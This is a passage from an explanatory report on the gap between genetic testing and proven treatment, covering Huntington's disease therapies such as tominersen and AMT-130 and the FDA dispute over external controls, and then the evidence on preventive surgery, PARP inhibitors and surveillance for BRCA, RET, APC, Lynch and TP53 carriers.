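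Tetrabenazine can cause depression and suicidal thoughts, a serious drawback in a disease that already raises the risk of suicide. The FDA approved two related drugs for Huntington's, deutetrabenazine in 2017 and valbenazine in 2023. None of the three slows the loss of neurons.

### Tominersen

Tominersen, from Ionis and Roche, was the first drug to lower huntingtin in people. It is a short synthetic strand that binds to huntingtin RNA, the working copy of the gene that cells use to make the protein, and causes the cell to destroy the RNA. The drug lowers both the normal and the expanded protein. *Intrathecal Therapies for Neurodegenerative Diseases* reports that in the first trial, monthly injections into the spinal fluid lowered the expanded protein there by up to 40 percent.

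Roche then ran a much larger trial, GENERATION HD1, with 791 patients in the early stages of the disease. They received 120 milligrams every eight weeks, the same dose every 16 weeks, or a placebo. In March 2021 Roche stopped dosing on the advice of an independent committee that had reviewed the interim results. Patients who received the drug every eight weeks had declined faster than those on placebo, and patients who received it every 16 weeks had done no better than the placebo group.

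The drug lowered the protein as intended, but patients did not benefit. In the Concorde trial, early AZT had similarly raised CD4 counts without prolonging survival. Lowering huntingtin may still help, because there are at least three other explanations for the failure. The dose may have been toxic, patients may have needed the normal protein they lost, or too little of the drug may have reached the striatum.

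When Roche reanalyzed the results, younger patients with milder disease seemed to have done better on the less frequent dose. Patterns found after a trial fails are often due to chance, so Roche tested this pattern in a new trial, GENERATION HD2. It enrolled about 300 people aged 25 to 50 and gave them 60 or 100 milligrams, or a placebo, every 16 weeks. In April 2025 the trial's independent committee recommended dropping the lower dose and continuing the higher one. Roche expected the trial to finish in 2026.

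### Votoplam and similar pills

PTC Therapeutics developed votoplam, a pill that would avoid both surgery and repeated spinal injections. It changes how cells edit huntingtin RNA so that the RNA includes a premature stop signal, which causes the cell to destroy the RNA. The drug spreads through the whole body and lowers both normal and mutant huntingtin.

In a 159-patient trial reported in May 2025, 12 weeks of votoplam lowered huntingtin in the blood by roughly a quarter at the lower dose and a third at the higher one. Patients showed some signs of slower decline after a year, but the trial was too small and short to establish that. Votoplam was still experimental in 2026, and Novartis, which had licensed it in 2024, planned a larger trial to learn whether it slows the disease. Tominersen had also lowered huntingtin without slowing the disease, so votoplam's effect on the protein is weak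 grounds for expecting it to help patients.

Novartis had already abandoned a similar pill, branaplam, in 2022 because it appeared to damage nerves outside the brain. Skyhawk is testing a pill called SKY-0515, which lowers both huntingtin and one of the repair proteins that lengthen the repeat. If it works, researchers may find it hard to tell which effect was responsible.

### How AMT-130 works

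AMT-130, also called ifezuntirgene inilparvovec, is a gene therapy from the company uniQure. Surgeons use MRI scans to guide a thin tube into the striatum and infuse a harmless virus that carries a gene into neurons. The neurons then make a small piece of RNA that blocks the production of huntingtin. *AMT-130 at Four Years*, from HDBuzz, a news site that scientists write for families with Huntington's, explains that the aim is to lower both the normal and the expanded protein permanently after one operation.

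AMT-130 has two possible advantages over tominersen. It goes directly into the striatum, and it blocks a short, especially toxic fragment of huntingtin that tominersen does not block. But a patient who does badly on AMT-130 cannot stop the treatment.

By November 2026, 51 people had received AMT-130, according to uniQure (2026). The American study randomly assigned 26 patients with early symptoms to a low dose (6), a high dose (10) or sham surgery, an imitation operation without the drug (10). Four of the patients who had sham surgery later received the treatment. A European study gave it to 13 more patients, who all knew they were getting it, and 18 more received it in later groups.

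The American study compared treated patients with the sham group only for the first year. For longer periods, uniQure compared them with patients outside the trial, an external control drawn from the international registry Enroll-HD.

### Results after three and four years

In September, uniQure (2025) announced that the disease had progressed 75 percent more slowly over three years in 12 high-dose patients than in 940 matched people from Enroll-HD. On a composite score of movement, thinking and everyday function, the treated patients lost 0.38 points and the comparison group lost 1.52. Everyday function alone declined 60 percent more slowly. Neurofilament light, which normally rises as the disease advances, was 8 percent below its starting level in the high-dose patients. The low dose had no consistent effect.

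The four-year results in September 2026 were weaker. On the composite score, again the main measure, uniQure (2026) reported 44 percent slowing, but this was not statistically significant. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven.

| Composite score | Treated patients | External control | Slowing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, 12 patients, original control | −0.38 | −1.52 | 75% | 0.003 |
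| Three years, 15 patients, updated control | −0.28 | −1.39 | 80% | 0.005 |
| Four years, 12 patients, updated control | −0.90 | −1.61 | 44% | 0.144 |

uniQure blamed the comparison group. It had switched to a newer version of the Enroll-HD data, in which 53 percent of the four-year measurements were missing. People who left the registry had been declining faster than those who stayed, so the remaining group looked healthier than untreated patients really are. Against the older version of the data, the slowing was 54 percent and statistically significant (p = 0.041), but uniQure ran that comparison only after seeing the results.

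The missing data explain only part of the change. The first 12 high-dose patients had lost 0.38 points after three years and 0.90 after four. They therefore lost about half a point in the fourth year, roughly what the original comparison group lost in an average year. By this measure, they kept the advantage they had gained by the third year but did not add to it.

The results for everyday function were more favourable. The treated patients had lost 0.36 points after three years and 0.37 after four, while the comparison group had lost 0.94 after four years. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), although uniQure did not adjust the p-value for testing several measures. MarketBeat's *uniQure CEO Defends Huntington's Therapy Data, Sees Opportunity Ahead of FDA Decision* reports the company's argument that the other parts of the composite are performance tests, which vary more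 from one visit to the next. With 12 patients, a few bad test days could move the average. Ratings of everyday function can be biased instead, because they depend partly on what patients and families say, and people who have had brain surgery may hope it worked.

The low-dose patients had the same operation and the same attention from doctors, but after four years they had lost 1.94 points on the composite score, compared with 0.91 in the high-dose group. If hope or extra care explained the high-dose results, the low-dose patients should have benefited too. The comparison is still weak, because each group had only 12 people and patients were not randomly assigned to a dose across the two studies as a whole.

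Five high-dose patients had serious inflammation of the brain or spinal cord that doctors attributed to the treatment, and all five recovered. One low-dose patient died by suicide about five years after treatment. The investigator judged the death unrelated to the drug.

### The FDA's reversals

According to CGTLive (2025), a trade publication, uniQure said the FDA had agreed in December 2024 to consider an application supported by the existing trials and an external control. The company planned to seek accelerated approval, the faster route that the FDA created during the AIDS epidemic.

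In November 2025, weeks after the three-year results, the FDA told uniQure that it "no longer agrees" that the data were adequate. After the two sides met in January 2026, the agency recommended a new randomised trial with sham surgery, in which neither patients nor the doctors assessing them would know who had received the drug (HDBuzz, *The road ahead for uniQure*, 2026).

In March an unnamed senior FDA official called AMT-130 a failed product, according to Bloomberg's *UniQure Huntington Drug a Failed Product, FDA Official Says* (2026). BioSpace's *FDA Official Fires Back at UniQure, Doubles Down on Sham-Controlled Trial* reports that the official also denied that the agency ever promised to accept the external control. uniQure replied that it had written confirmation from as late as June 2025. The words "no longer agrees" suggest some earlier agreement, but they reached the public through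 uniQure.

By June the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for gene therapies, had both left. At a meeting that month, the agency told uniQure that it could apply for approval based on the three-year data after all. The data still came from the same 12 high-dose patients, so new evidence cannot explain the change. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, reported that some analysts saw the new leadership as more flexible.

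uniQure applied in the United States and Britain on 2 September 2026, before it released the four-year results, which were not part of the American application. On 2 November the FDA accepted that application for priority review, with a target date of 1 May 2027. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* points out that acceptance only means the review can start. The FDA also said it was tentatively planning a public meeting of outside experts. Later in November, MarketBeat's *uniQure Prepares for Potential FDA Panel on Huntington's Gene Therapy* (2026) reported that the company was planning mock panels to prepare for it.

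### The case for external controls

The European Huntington's Disease Network (EHDN, 2025) defends external controls where a treatment is invasive, patients are few and follow-up lasts years. uniQure used propensity score matching, which is meant to imitate random assignment. Statisticians use characteristics such as age, repeat count and test scores to estimate how likely each person is to be in the treated group, then compare treated patients with untreated people who have similar estimates. EHDN notes that American and European regulators have approved several advanced therapies, including gene therapies, on comparisons of this kind.

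The ethical argument is about the burden on control patients. Fierce Biotech's *Pressure builds as back-and-forth between uniQure and FDA intensifies* quotes Walid Abi-Saab, uniQure's chief medical officer, warning that patients might wait two or three years to learn they had received sham surgery, and by then be too ill to benefit from the drug. They would also be unable to try other experimental treatments in the meantime.

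uniQure and the FDA disagreed even about what the sham operation would involve. Abi-Saab described up to 12 hours under anaesthesia and a shallow hole in the skull. The FDA official described about 30 minutes under anaesthesia and one to three nicks in the scalp. The shorter operation would be much easier to justify, but it would not shorten the years of waiting. A spokesman for the US health department also pointed out that uniQure had already given ten patients sham surgery in its own study.

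### The case against them

Matching can balance only what researchers have measured. People who volunteer for experimental brain surgery and pass the surgeons' screening may have more family support or better general health than registry patients with the same test scores. Patients in Enroll-HD also have no reason to expect improvement. Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA rejects uniQure Huntington's gene therapy AMT-130, demands randomised trial* (2026) reports the FDA official's argument that these patients cannot show a placebo effect, while people who have had the operation can.

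The official also noted that in the first year of the American study, treated patients did no better than the sham group but did better than the external control. If both results are right, part of the apparent benefit may come from being in a trial.

However, the sham comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The original external control lost about half a point a year on the composite score, so even 75 percent slowing would make a difference of less than 0.4 points in the first year. With only ten patients in the sham group, ordinary variation could hide a difference that small. HDBuzz notes that this part of the study was designed to test safety. The result casts doubt on the size of the benefit but doesn't rule one out.

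The official's other example is tominersen, which looked promising in early studies but failed against placebo. The four-year AMT-130 data show a more direct problem. When uniQure switched to a different version of the registry, the result on its main measure went from significant to not significant, although the treated patients were the same. A randomised control group can lose patients too, but researchers can follow everyone on the same schedule and work much harder to keep them from dropping out.

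External controls are good enough when a treatment's effect is much larger than any plausible bias, as streptomycin's was in tuberculous meningitis. AMT-130's effect is harder to judge this way because Huntington's progresses slowly and at different speeds in different people. The existing results justify a larger trial, but they do not prove that the drug works. Whether patients should be able to get it before that trial ends depends on how much risk people with a fatal disease should be allowed to take.

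### The next trial, and a gap that is still open

The trial that uniQure and the FDA have planned is a compromise. It will randomly assign about 200 patients, two thirds to AMT-130 and one third to standard care, and compare their everyday function after three years. Random assignment guards against hidden differences between the groups. But nobody will have sham surgery, so patients will know whether they received AMT-130, and hope could influence the main measure.

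uniQure expected to begin screening patients by the end of 2026 and wants the trial to be well under way before any approval. Once doctors can prescribe AMT-130, few patients may agree to a one-in-three chance of going without it. Wilson and Jungner had the same worry about treatments that doctors come to believe in before anyone has tested them properly.

The gap in Huntington's disease remains open, 33 years after the discovery of the gene and about 40 years after the first predictive tests. If relief of symptoms counts, partial benefit came in 2008, 22 years after those tests, but tetrabenazine does not affect the disease itself. Accelerated approval in May 2027 would not establish a date for partial benefit, because it would come before the benefit was confirmed. A patient treated in early 2027 will reach the three-year mark in 2030, so proof of partial benefit from this trial would come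 at least 44 years after the first predictive tests. That proof would apply only to people who already have symptoms, and healthy carriers would need a separate trial.

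## Hereditary cancer risk: from genetic tests to surgery and drugs, 1991 to 2026

Surgeons could remove breasts, ovaries and colons to prevent cancer long before anyone could test for the genes that put people at high risk. So when women learned from a commercial test in 1996 that they carried a BRCA1 or BRCA2 variant, preventive operations already existed, but proof that the operations worked took another three to six years. The operations also removed healthy organs to prevent a cancer that some carriers would never have had. Drugs that exploit the BRCA defect became available in 2014, but they treat the cancer and leave the inherited risk in place.

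### How a risk gene differs from a disease

BRCA1 and BRCA2 carry the instructions for proteins that help repair damaged DNA. As the National Cancer Institute's *BRCA Gene Changes* explains, everyone has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. A carrier has inherited one faulty copy, but the other still works, so her cells can repair their DNA and she is not ill. If a cell in her breast or ovary also loses the working copy, it can no longer repair certain DNA breaks accurately. It then accumulates mutations, some of which may make it cancerous, though many carriers never develop such a cancer.

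The standard risk estimates come from *Risks of breast, ovarian, and contralateral breast cancer* (Kuchenbaecker, Hopper and colleagues, 2017). The study included 6,036 BRCA1 and 3,820 BRCA2 carriers, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Estimates Risks of Breast and Ovarian Cancers in BRCA1/2-Mutation Carriers*. The general-population figures are from Massachusetts General Hospital.

| | Breast cancer | Ovarian cancer |
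|---|---|---|
| Women with a BRCA1 variant, by age 80 | 72% | 44% |
| Women with a BRCA2 variant, by age 80 | 69% | 17% |
| Women in general, lifetime | 10–12% | 1–2% |

If 100 women with BRCA1 variants all had their breasts removed, about 28 of them would therefore have had the surgery even though they would not have developed breast cancer by 80, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. Family history gives a hint, because breast cancer risk rises with the number of affected relatives, but NEJM Journal Watch notes that ovarian cancer risk does not. The risk is also spread over decades. Even when it peaks, in a woman's forties for BRCA1 and fifties for BRCA2, about 3 percent of carriers develop breast cancer each year, so a woman usually has time to decide.

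The first women tested received higher risk estimates. In 1997 the usual estimate for a BRCA1 carrier with a strong family history was an 85 percent chance of breast cancer by age 70. The review *BRCA Mutations and Breast Cancer Prevention* cites Kuchenbaecker's estimate of 66 percent by the same age. Researchers had found the genes by studying families with many cases, and such families probably have other risk factors too.

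### The first tests and the 1997 advice

Mary-Claire King's group traced a breast cancer gene to chromosome 17 in 1990. Researchers at the University of Utah and the company Myriad Genetics identified BRCA1 in 1994, and a British-led group identified BRCA2 in 1995. Two American companies, OncorMed and Myriad, began selling tests in 1996. Myriad's patents kept most American competitors out of the market until 2013, when the Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent natural DNA.

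About one in 40 Ashkenazi Jews carries a BRCA variant, and some of the first tests looked only for a few variants that are common in this group. NewYork-Presbyterian warns that such limited tests can miss other harmful variants in the same genes. But a full test sometimes finds a variant whose effect nobody knows.

Doctors did not know what to advise carriers. A task force convened by the US National Human Genome Research Institute reviewed the evidence and debated it for 14 months. It concluded in *Recommendations for follow-up care of individuals with an inherited predisposition to cancer* (Burke, Daly and colleagues, 1997) that nobody knew whether any measure reduced carriers' risk. The task force made no recommendation for or against removing the breasts or ovaries, because "evidence of benefit is lacking" and some women had developed cancer even after the operations.

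The task force did recommend surveillance, but based this only on expert opinion. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Multi-Site Study Publishes Interim Follow-Up and Treatment Recommendations* (1997), it advised carriers to examine their own breasts monthly from about age 20 and start having mammograms between 25 and 35. It also advised women with BRCA1 variants to have regular ultrasound scans of the ovaries and a blood test for CA-125, a protein that ovarian tumours often release. The task force acknowledged that X-rays might themselves cause cancer in young carriers. It advised people to take the genetic test within a research study, so that doctors could counsel them properly and learn what happened to them.

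By Wilson and Jungner's principles, this was a poor basis for screening anyone. But Burke's group was advising women who already had a positive result and had to decide what to do about it, if anything.

### Evidence on removing the breasts

Much of the missing evidence was already in the Mayo Clinic's files. Surgeons there had been removing healthy breasts since 1960 from women with a family history of breast cancer, worrying biopsies, or tissue too lumpy for a clear mammogram. Lynn Hartmann's group went through the records of about 2,500 women, according to CancerNetwork. She presented the first results at a conference in San Diego in April 1997, a few weeks after the task force published its advice.

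*Efficacy of bilateral prophylactic mastectomy in women with a family history* (Hartmann, Schaid and colleagues, 1999) reported on 639 women with a family history of breast cancer who had had both breasts removed by 1993. Half of them were followed for at least 14 years. For the 425 at moderate risk, a standard statistical model predicted about 37 breast cancers without surgery, and only four occurred. Of the 214 at high risk, three (1.4 percent) developed breast cancer, compared with 156 (39 percent) of their 403 sisters who had not had the operation.

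The comparison with sisters exaggerates the benefit, because 115 of the sisters had developed breast cancer before the operation, and this was probably often the reason for it. Without those sisters and three whose dates of diagnosis are unknown, 38 of the remaining 285 (13 percent) later developed breast cancer. That still implies a reduction in risk of nearly 90 percent, close to the published estimate. Kirchner reports in *Tips from Other Journals* that two women in the high-risk group died of breast cancer, compared with an expected 10 to 31.

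Hardly any of these women had taken a gene test, since most had the operation before one existed. A carrier's daughter has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the variant, so some of them had presumably had their breasts removed because of a variant they did not carry. The most immediate benefit of the test was sparing such women the operation.

The first study to follow proven carriers forward in time came from a clinic in Rotterdam. Meijers-Heijboer, van Geel and colleagues (2001) considered a randomised trial unethical. Their study, *Breast Cancer after Prophylactic Bilateral Mastectomy in Women*, followed 139 carriers, of whom 76 chose surgery and 63 chose surveillance. After about three years, none of the women who had surgery had developed breast cancer, while eight of those under surveillance had.

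This result is weaker than it looks. Four of the eight women with cancer learned they carried a variant only after the cancer appeared, and some may have taken the test because of it. Carriers who stayed healthy and never took the test could not enter the study, so the study probably overstated how often cancer occurs without surgery. Without those four women, the comparison is four cancers against none, a difference that chance alone could produce about one time in eight.

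Larger studies removed the doubt. Domchek, Friebel and colleagues (2010, *Association of risk-reducing surgery in BRCA1 or BRCA2 mutation carriers*) followed 2,482 carriers at 22 centres in Europe and North America. They found no breast cancers among 247 women who had their breasts removed and 98 among 1,372 who did not. Willert, Mellemkjær and colleagues (2025, *Time trends, uptake, and oncological effects of risk-reducing surgeries*) followed 3,067 Danish carriers from the day each got her test result and found that breast removal cut the rate of breast cancer by 94 percent.

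The gap therefore lasted three years from the 1996 tests if we accept evidence from the women in Hartmann's study, or five if we accept only evidence from proven carriers. Either way, it was much shorter than the gaps in HIV or tuberculosis, because researchers only had to evaluate an operation that surgeons already performed.

Many women with breast cancer are cured, so preventive mastectomy prevents fewer deaths than cancers. In a Dutch study of 2,857 carriers, *Survival after bilateral risk-reducing mastectomy in healthy BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers*, 99.7 percent of BRCA1 carriers who had the surgery had not died of breast cancer by age 65, compared with 93 percent of those under surveillance. For BRCA2 carriers, the figures were 100 and 98 percent. The operation would therefore prevent about seven breast cancer deaths by that age per 100 women with BRCA1 variants, but only about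 two per 100 women with BRCA2 variants.

### Evidence on removing the ovaries

The case for removing the ovaries is stronger in one respect, because doctors have no reliable way to find ovarian cancer early. No study has shown that the ultrasound scans and CA-125 tests recommended by the 1997 task force save carriers' lives. European guidelines now advise removing the ovaries and fallopian tubes at 35 to 40 for BRCA1 carriers and 40 to 45 for BRCA2 carriers, as Willert and colleagues report. The operation ends a woman's fertility and brings on menopause at once. Early menopause weakens the bones and probably raises the risk of heart disease.

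Before 2002 the evidence was limited. *Preventing BRCA-related cancers* describes a 1999 study by Timothy Rebbeck and colleagues that compared 43 BRCA1 carriers who had their ovaries removed with 79 who did not. Breast cancer was about half as common in the women who had the operation, which made sense because the ovaries produce hormones that stimulate breast tissue. Other researchers wanted prospective studies done before the operation became routine.

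Two larger studies appeared in the same journal issue in May 2002. Noah Kauff's group in New York offered 170 carriers aged 35 or over a choice between surgery and surveillance, and followed them for about two years. Rebbeck's group used records from 11 registries to compare 259 carriers who had the operation with 292 similar women who did not, over eight or nine years (11 for breast cancer). The National Cancer Institute's *Preventive Surgery Can Reduce Cancer Risk in Women with BRCA Gene Mutations* gives the results.

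| Study and type of cancer | With surgery | Without surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Kauff: ovary or abdominal lining | 1 of 98 | 5 of 72 |
| Kauff: breast | 3 of 98 | 8 of 72 |
| Rebbeck: ovary or abdominal lining | 8 of 259 | 58 of 292 |
| Rebbeck: breast | 21 of 99 | 60 of 142 |

Six of the eight cancers in the surgery group of Rebbeck's study were early ovarian tumours that surgeons found during the operation. The other two arose later in the lining of the abdomen, which the operation leaves in place.

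Domchek and colleagues then reported that 3 percent of the women who had their ovaries removed died of any cause during the study, compared with 10 percent of those who did not. The rate of ovarian cancer after surgery was 72 percent lower among women who had never had breast cancer and 86 percent lower among those who had. Breast cancer also seemed less common after surgery, by 37 percent in BRCA1 carriers and 64 percent in BRCA2 carriers. MDedge noted that the earlier lack of proof may have led some doctors and patients to avoid the surgery.

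### A benefit that mostly disappeared

Much of the apparent protection against breast cancer from removing the ovaries and fallopian tubes came from how researchers had counted. *Risk-reducing salpingo-oophorectomy, natural menopause, and breast cancer risk* (Mavaddat, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) describes two errors in the earlier studies.

One problem is cancer-induced testing bias. Many women take a BRCA test because they have just developed breast cancer. If a study includes the years before their test, each of these women is guaranteed to add a cancer to the group without surgery. The Rotterdam study had the same problem.

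The other is immortal person-time bias. A woman who has preventive surgery four years after joining a study must have been free of cancer for those four years, and they should count as time without surgery. Suppose 50 women never have the operation and develop ten cancers in 400 woman-years, a rate of 2.5 percent a year. Another 50 women have the operation after a total of 200 woman-years without cancer. The correct rate without surgery is ten cancers in 600 woman-years, or 1.7 percent a year. A study that leaves out the 200 years will report that surgery cuts the risk by a third, even if it has no effect.

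To test how much study design mattered, *Breast cancer risk after salpingo-oophorectomy in healthy BRCA1/2 mutation carriers* (2015) applied the methods of four earlier studies to Dutch national data and found similar reductions in breast cancer, of between 38 and 64 percent. When it instead started follow-up at each woman's genetic test result, excluded women who had already had cancer, and counted the time before surgery as time without surgery, it found no benefit. The estimated rate of breast cancer was 9 percent higher after the operation, a difference well within the range of chance.

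Mavaddat and colleagues followed 3,877 carriers after their genetic tests and found that removing the ovaries and fallopian tubes did not lower breast cancer risk for BRCA1 carriers. The surgery may lower the risk for BRCA2 carriers, starting about five years afterward. A 2023 meta-analysis, *Breast Cancer Risk and Breast-Cancer-Specific Mortality following Risk-Reducing Salpingo-Oophorectomy in BRCA Carriers*, also found a lower risk only for BRCA2 carriers.

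An editorial published with the 2002 studies presented the choice between removing the ovaries and removing the breasts as depending partly on how much protection against breast cancer a woman wanted. For more than a decade, the mistake may have led some BRCA1 carriers to keep their breasts because they believed that removing their ovaries had halved their risk of breast cancer.

The evidence that removing the ovaries reduces ovarian cancer is much stronger, even though the same errors could have inflated the estimate. The reduction is larger, and removing the organ in which a cancer starts prevents it more directly than changing hormone levels does. The effect on survival is less certain. Willert and colleagues found no clear difference in deaths after ovary removal alone, but only 15 women in that group had died, too few to tell whether there was one.

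### What carriers chose

Women at risk of carrying a BRCA variant have been much more likely to ask for a test than people at risk of Huntington's disease. At the Rotterdam clinic, 57 percent of healthy women with a 50 percent chance of carrying a variant asked for the test, compared with about 17 percent for Huntington's in Britain. The comparison overstates demand for BRCA testing, because the Rotterdam figure covers only families the clinic already knew. But the difference is consistent with people being more willing to take a test when they can act on the result. Later studies found little lasting distress after BRCA testing, according to a summary by the National Cancer Institute.

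Most carriers do not have their breasts removed. About half had the operation at the Rotterdam clinic, as did 42 percent of BRCA1 carriers in the larger Dutch study. In Denmark, only 21 percent had it within ten years of their test, while about twice as many had their ovaries removed. Breast removal can cause chronic pain and change how a woman feels about her body, and a reconstructed breast usually has little sensation.

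Surveillance has also become a better alternative. Mammograms work badly in young women, whose breast tissue is dense. Of the eight cancers in the Rotterdam study, four appeared between screening visits and mammography identified only two. Six of the women had an MRI scan at diagnosis, and it showed the cancer in all six. In 2004 Mieke Kriege and colleagues confirmed MRI's advantage in 1,909 Dutch women at high risk. MRI detected 80 percent of the invasive breast cancers, and mammography detected 33 percent. Given the survival figures, a BRCA2 carrier with good MRI surveillance can reasonably choose to keep her breasts.

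### PARP inhibitors

The defect that causes BRCA cancers also makes them vulnerable. PARP inhibitors are drugs that block PARP, a family of enzymes that cells use to repair a different kind of DNA damage. They work as follows:

1. Every cell suffers frequent breaks in one of the two strands of its DNA. PARP detects these breaks and calls in other proteins to mend them.
2. With PARP blocked, some breaks remain. The drug also traps PARP on the DNA, where it gets in the way.
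3. When the cell copies its DNA before dividing, the copying machinery runs into these obstacles and both strands can break.
4. A healthy cell repairs a double break accurately by using the newly made copy of the same DNA as a template. It needs BRCA1 and BRCA2 for this.
5. A tumour cell that has lost its working BRCA copy cannot use this route. It has to rejoin the broken ends carelessly or leave them broken, and after enough errors it dies.

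Carriers' healthy cells survive because they still have one working copy of the gene. Geneticists call it synthetic lethality when a cell can survive losing either of two functions but not both.

Two British-led groups published the idea in the same issue of *Nature* in April 2005. Helen Bryant, Thomas Helleday and colleagues showed that PARP inhibitors killed cells without BRCA2 at doses that other cells tolerated. Hannah Farmer, Alan Ashworth and colleagues found that cells lacking BRCA1 were more than 50 times as sensitive to the inhibitors as normal cells, and cells lacking BRCA2 more than 100 times. Companies were already developing PARP inhibitors to strengthen chemotherapy, so tests in patients began quickly. In a first trial of olaparib in 60 patients with various cancers, published in 2009, tumours shrank only in patients with BRCA variants.

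The FDA approved olaparib in December 2014 for carriers with advanced ovarian cancer who had received at least three courses of chemotherapy. That was 20 years after the discovery of BRCA1 and nine years after the two papers. The approval relied on data from 137 patients, with no comparison group. Tumours shrank in 34 percent of them, typically for about eight months. In 2022 the manufacturer withdrew the drug for this use in the United States, after a later trial suggested that such heavily treated patients might live longer on chemotherapy. Tumour shrinkage was an unreliable surrogate endpoint here, as CD4 counts had been for AZT.

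Olaparib worked better when patients took it earlier. In the SOLO1 trial, 391 women with newly diagnosed advanced ovarian cancer and a BRCA variant took olaparib or a placebo for up to two years after chemotherapy. After seven years, 67 percent of the olaparib group and 47 percent of the placebo group were alive.

The OlympiA trial tested olaparib in 1,836 carriers with early breast cancer that had a high chance of returning. After standard treatment, they were randomly assigned to take olaparib or a placebo for a year. In 2021 the investigators reported that 86 percent of the olaparib group were alive without invasive cancer after three years, compared with 77 percent of the placebo group. After six years, 87.5 percent of the olaparib group and 83.2 percent of the placebo group were alive.

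Tumours can become resistant to treatment, as tubercle bacilli and HIV do to single drugs. For example, a further mutation can restore the faulty BRCA gene in a tumour cell, so that the cell can repair double-strand DNA breaks again and its descendants survive.

A patient cured with the help of olaparib still has the variant in all her healthy cells, can develop a new cancer and may have passed the variant to her children. Doctors have not given the drug to healthy carriers to prevent cancer. It often causes nausea and anaemia, and a few patients who take it develop leukaemia. These risks would be hard to justify in someone who may never become ill.

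### RET, APC, Lynch syndrome and TP53

Other cancer genes became testable at about the same time, with very different results for the people who carried them.

| Gene | Main cancers | Gene linked to the syndrome | Main offer to healthy carriers | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RET | Thyroid | 1993 | Thyroid removal, often in childhood | Operations on the basis of the test from 1994, good long-term results by 2005 |
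| APC | Colon | 1991 | Colon removal | Established before the gene was known |
| Lynch syndrome genes | Colon, womb | 1993 onwards | Colonoscopy, aspirin | Colonoscopy by 2000, aspirin in 2011 |
| TP53 | Many | 1990 | Surveillance | Non-randomised studies only |

For the RET gene, there was almost no gap between the genetic test and treatment. Inherited RET variants cause medullary thyroid cancer in nearly everyone who has them. Before 1993, people in affected families had a yearly test for calcitonin, a hormone the tumour releases, and surgeons operated when it rose. By then, cancer had often already developed. In 1994 Samuel Wells and colleagues reported that they had removed the thyroids of 13 people because of a DNA test result. In 2005 his group described 50 carriers who had the operation by the age of 19. At least five years later, 44 had no sign of the disease.

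The operation was easy to accept because the cancer was almost certain to develop, it starts only in the thyroid, and a daily pill replaces thyroid hormone. Doctors choose the age for surgery based on the exact gene variant, and for the most dangerous one they recommend operating in the first year of life. Testing cannot wait until the child is old enough to consent, as it can for Huntington's disease, because the cancer may have spread by then.

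Treatment for people with a faulty APC gene preceded the genetic test by decades. The faulty gene causes hundreds or thousands of polyps to grow in the colon, usually from the teens. Without surgery, nearly all carriers develop cancer, at about 40 on average. Doctors could see the polyps, and surgeons were already removing affected people's colons before researchers identified the gene in 1991. The test mainly helped relatives who did not carry the variant, since they could stop having regular bowel examinations. Carriers who have had their colon removed still need monitoring, because polyps also grow in the small intestine.

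In 1999, the FDA granted accelerated approval to the anti-inflammatory drug celecoxib for APC carriers on limited evidence. In a six-month trial with 77 patients, the drug had reduced the number of polyps by 28 percent, compared with 4.5 percent on placebo. The manufacturer never completed the confirmatory trial and withdrew this use in 2011.

Lynch syndrome comes from faults in genes that correct copying errors in DNA. It causes cancers of the colon and womb, typically when people are in their forties. In 1997 Burke's task force recommended a colonoscopy every one to three years from the age of 20 to 25, even though no randomised trial had shown that this prevented deaths. In 2000 Heikki Järvinen and colleagues in Finland provided better evidence from a 15-year study. Of the 133 people who had colonoscopies every three years, 8 developed colon cancer and none died of it, while 19 of the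 119 who declined them developed it and 9 died. The people who declined may have differed in other ways, but that alone can't easily explain the difference in deaths.

Aspirin then became the first drug with randomised evidence that it prevents an inherited cancer. In the CAPP2 trial, led by John Burn at Newcastle University, 861 people with Lynch syndrome took 600 milligrams of aspirin a day or a placebo for about two years. The first analysis, in 2008, showed no benefit. Burn's group kept following the participants, and by 2011 those who had taken aspirin were developing fewer colon cancers. In the 2020 update, there were 40 cases among the 427 people given aspirin and 58 among the 434 given placebo. Short trials can therefore miss a real benefit that takes years to appear, as well as show an early one that later fades, as happened with AZT.

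Taking 600 milligrams of aspirin a day can cause stomach bleeding, so CAPP2's successor trial, CaPP3, gave 1,879 people one of three doses. In 2025 Burn's group reported that the lowest dose, 100 milligrams, seemed to protect as well as the higher ones. Nobody in CaPP3 took a placebo, so the claim that the low dose protects at all still depends on CAPP2.

Of these genes, a faulty TP53 is the hardest for a healthy carrier to manage. The gene's protein stops damaged cells from dividing. People who inherit a faulty copy have Li-Fraumeni syndrome, with a very high lifetime risk of cancers in the breast, brain, bones, muscles and adrenal glands, some of them in childhood. Women can have their breasts removed, but no operation can prevent the other cancers. Radiotherapy can also cause new tumours in carriers.

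Doctors can offer carriers frequent scans, including a yearly whole-body MRI. In 2016 Anita Villani and colleagues reported on 89 carriers in Canada and the United States, some of whom had accepted such a programme and some of whom had declined. Five-year survival was 89 percent with surveillance and 60 percent without. Part of that difference may be due to lead-time bias. If a scan finds a tumour two years before it would have caused symptoms, the patient lives two years longer after diagnosis even if treatment makes no difference. But many of the tumours the scans found were small enough for surgeons to remove, so some of the benefit is probably real. A British trial called MILI is now testing whether the diabetes drug metformin prevents cancer in adults with the syndrome.

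### Looking for prevention without surgery

For BRCA carriers the obvious drug to try was tamoxifen, which blocks the effect of oestrogen on breast tissue. In a large American trial reported in 1998, it halved the number of breast cancers in women at raised risk. Researchers later tested the women in the trial who had developed breast cancer and found only 19 BRCA carriers. Of the 11 with BRCA2 variants, three had taken tamoxifen and eight the placebo. Of the eight with BRCA1 variants, five had taken tamoxifen and three the placebo. These are too few cases to prove anything, but most BRCA1 tumours do not respond to oestrogen, so a drug that blocks it would be expected to help these women less.

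Surgeons are trying to reduce the harm from removing the ovaries. Many cancers called ovarian seem to begin in the fallopian tubes, so trials in Europe and North America are testing whether carriers can have only the tubes removed at first and keep their ovaries until nearer the natural age of menopause. It will take many years to learn whether this prevents as many cancers as removing both at once.

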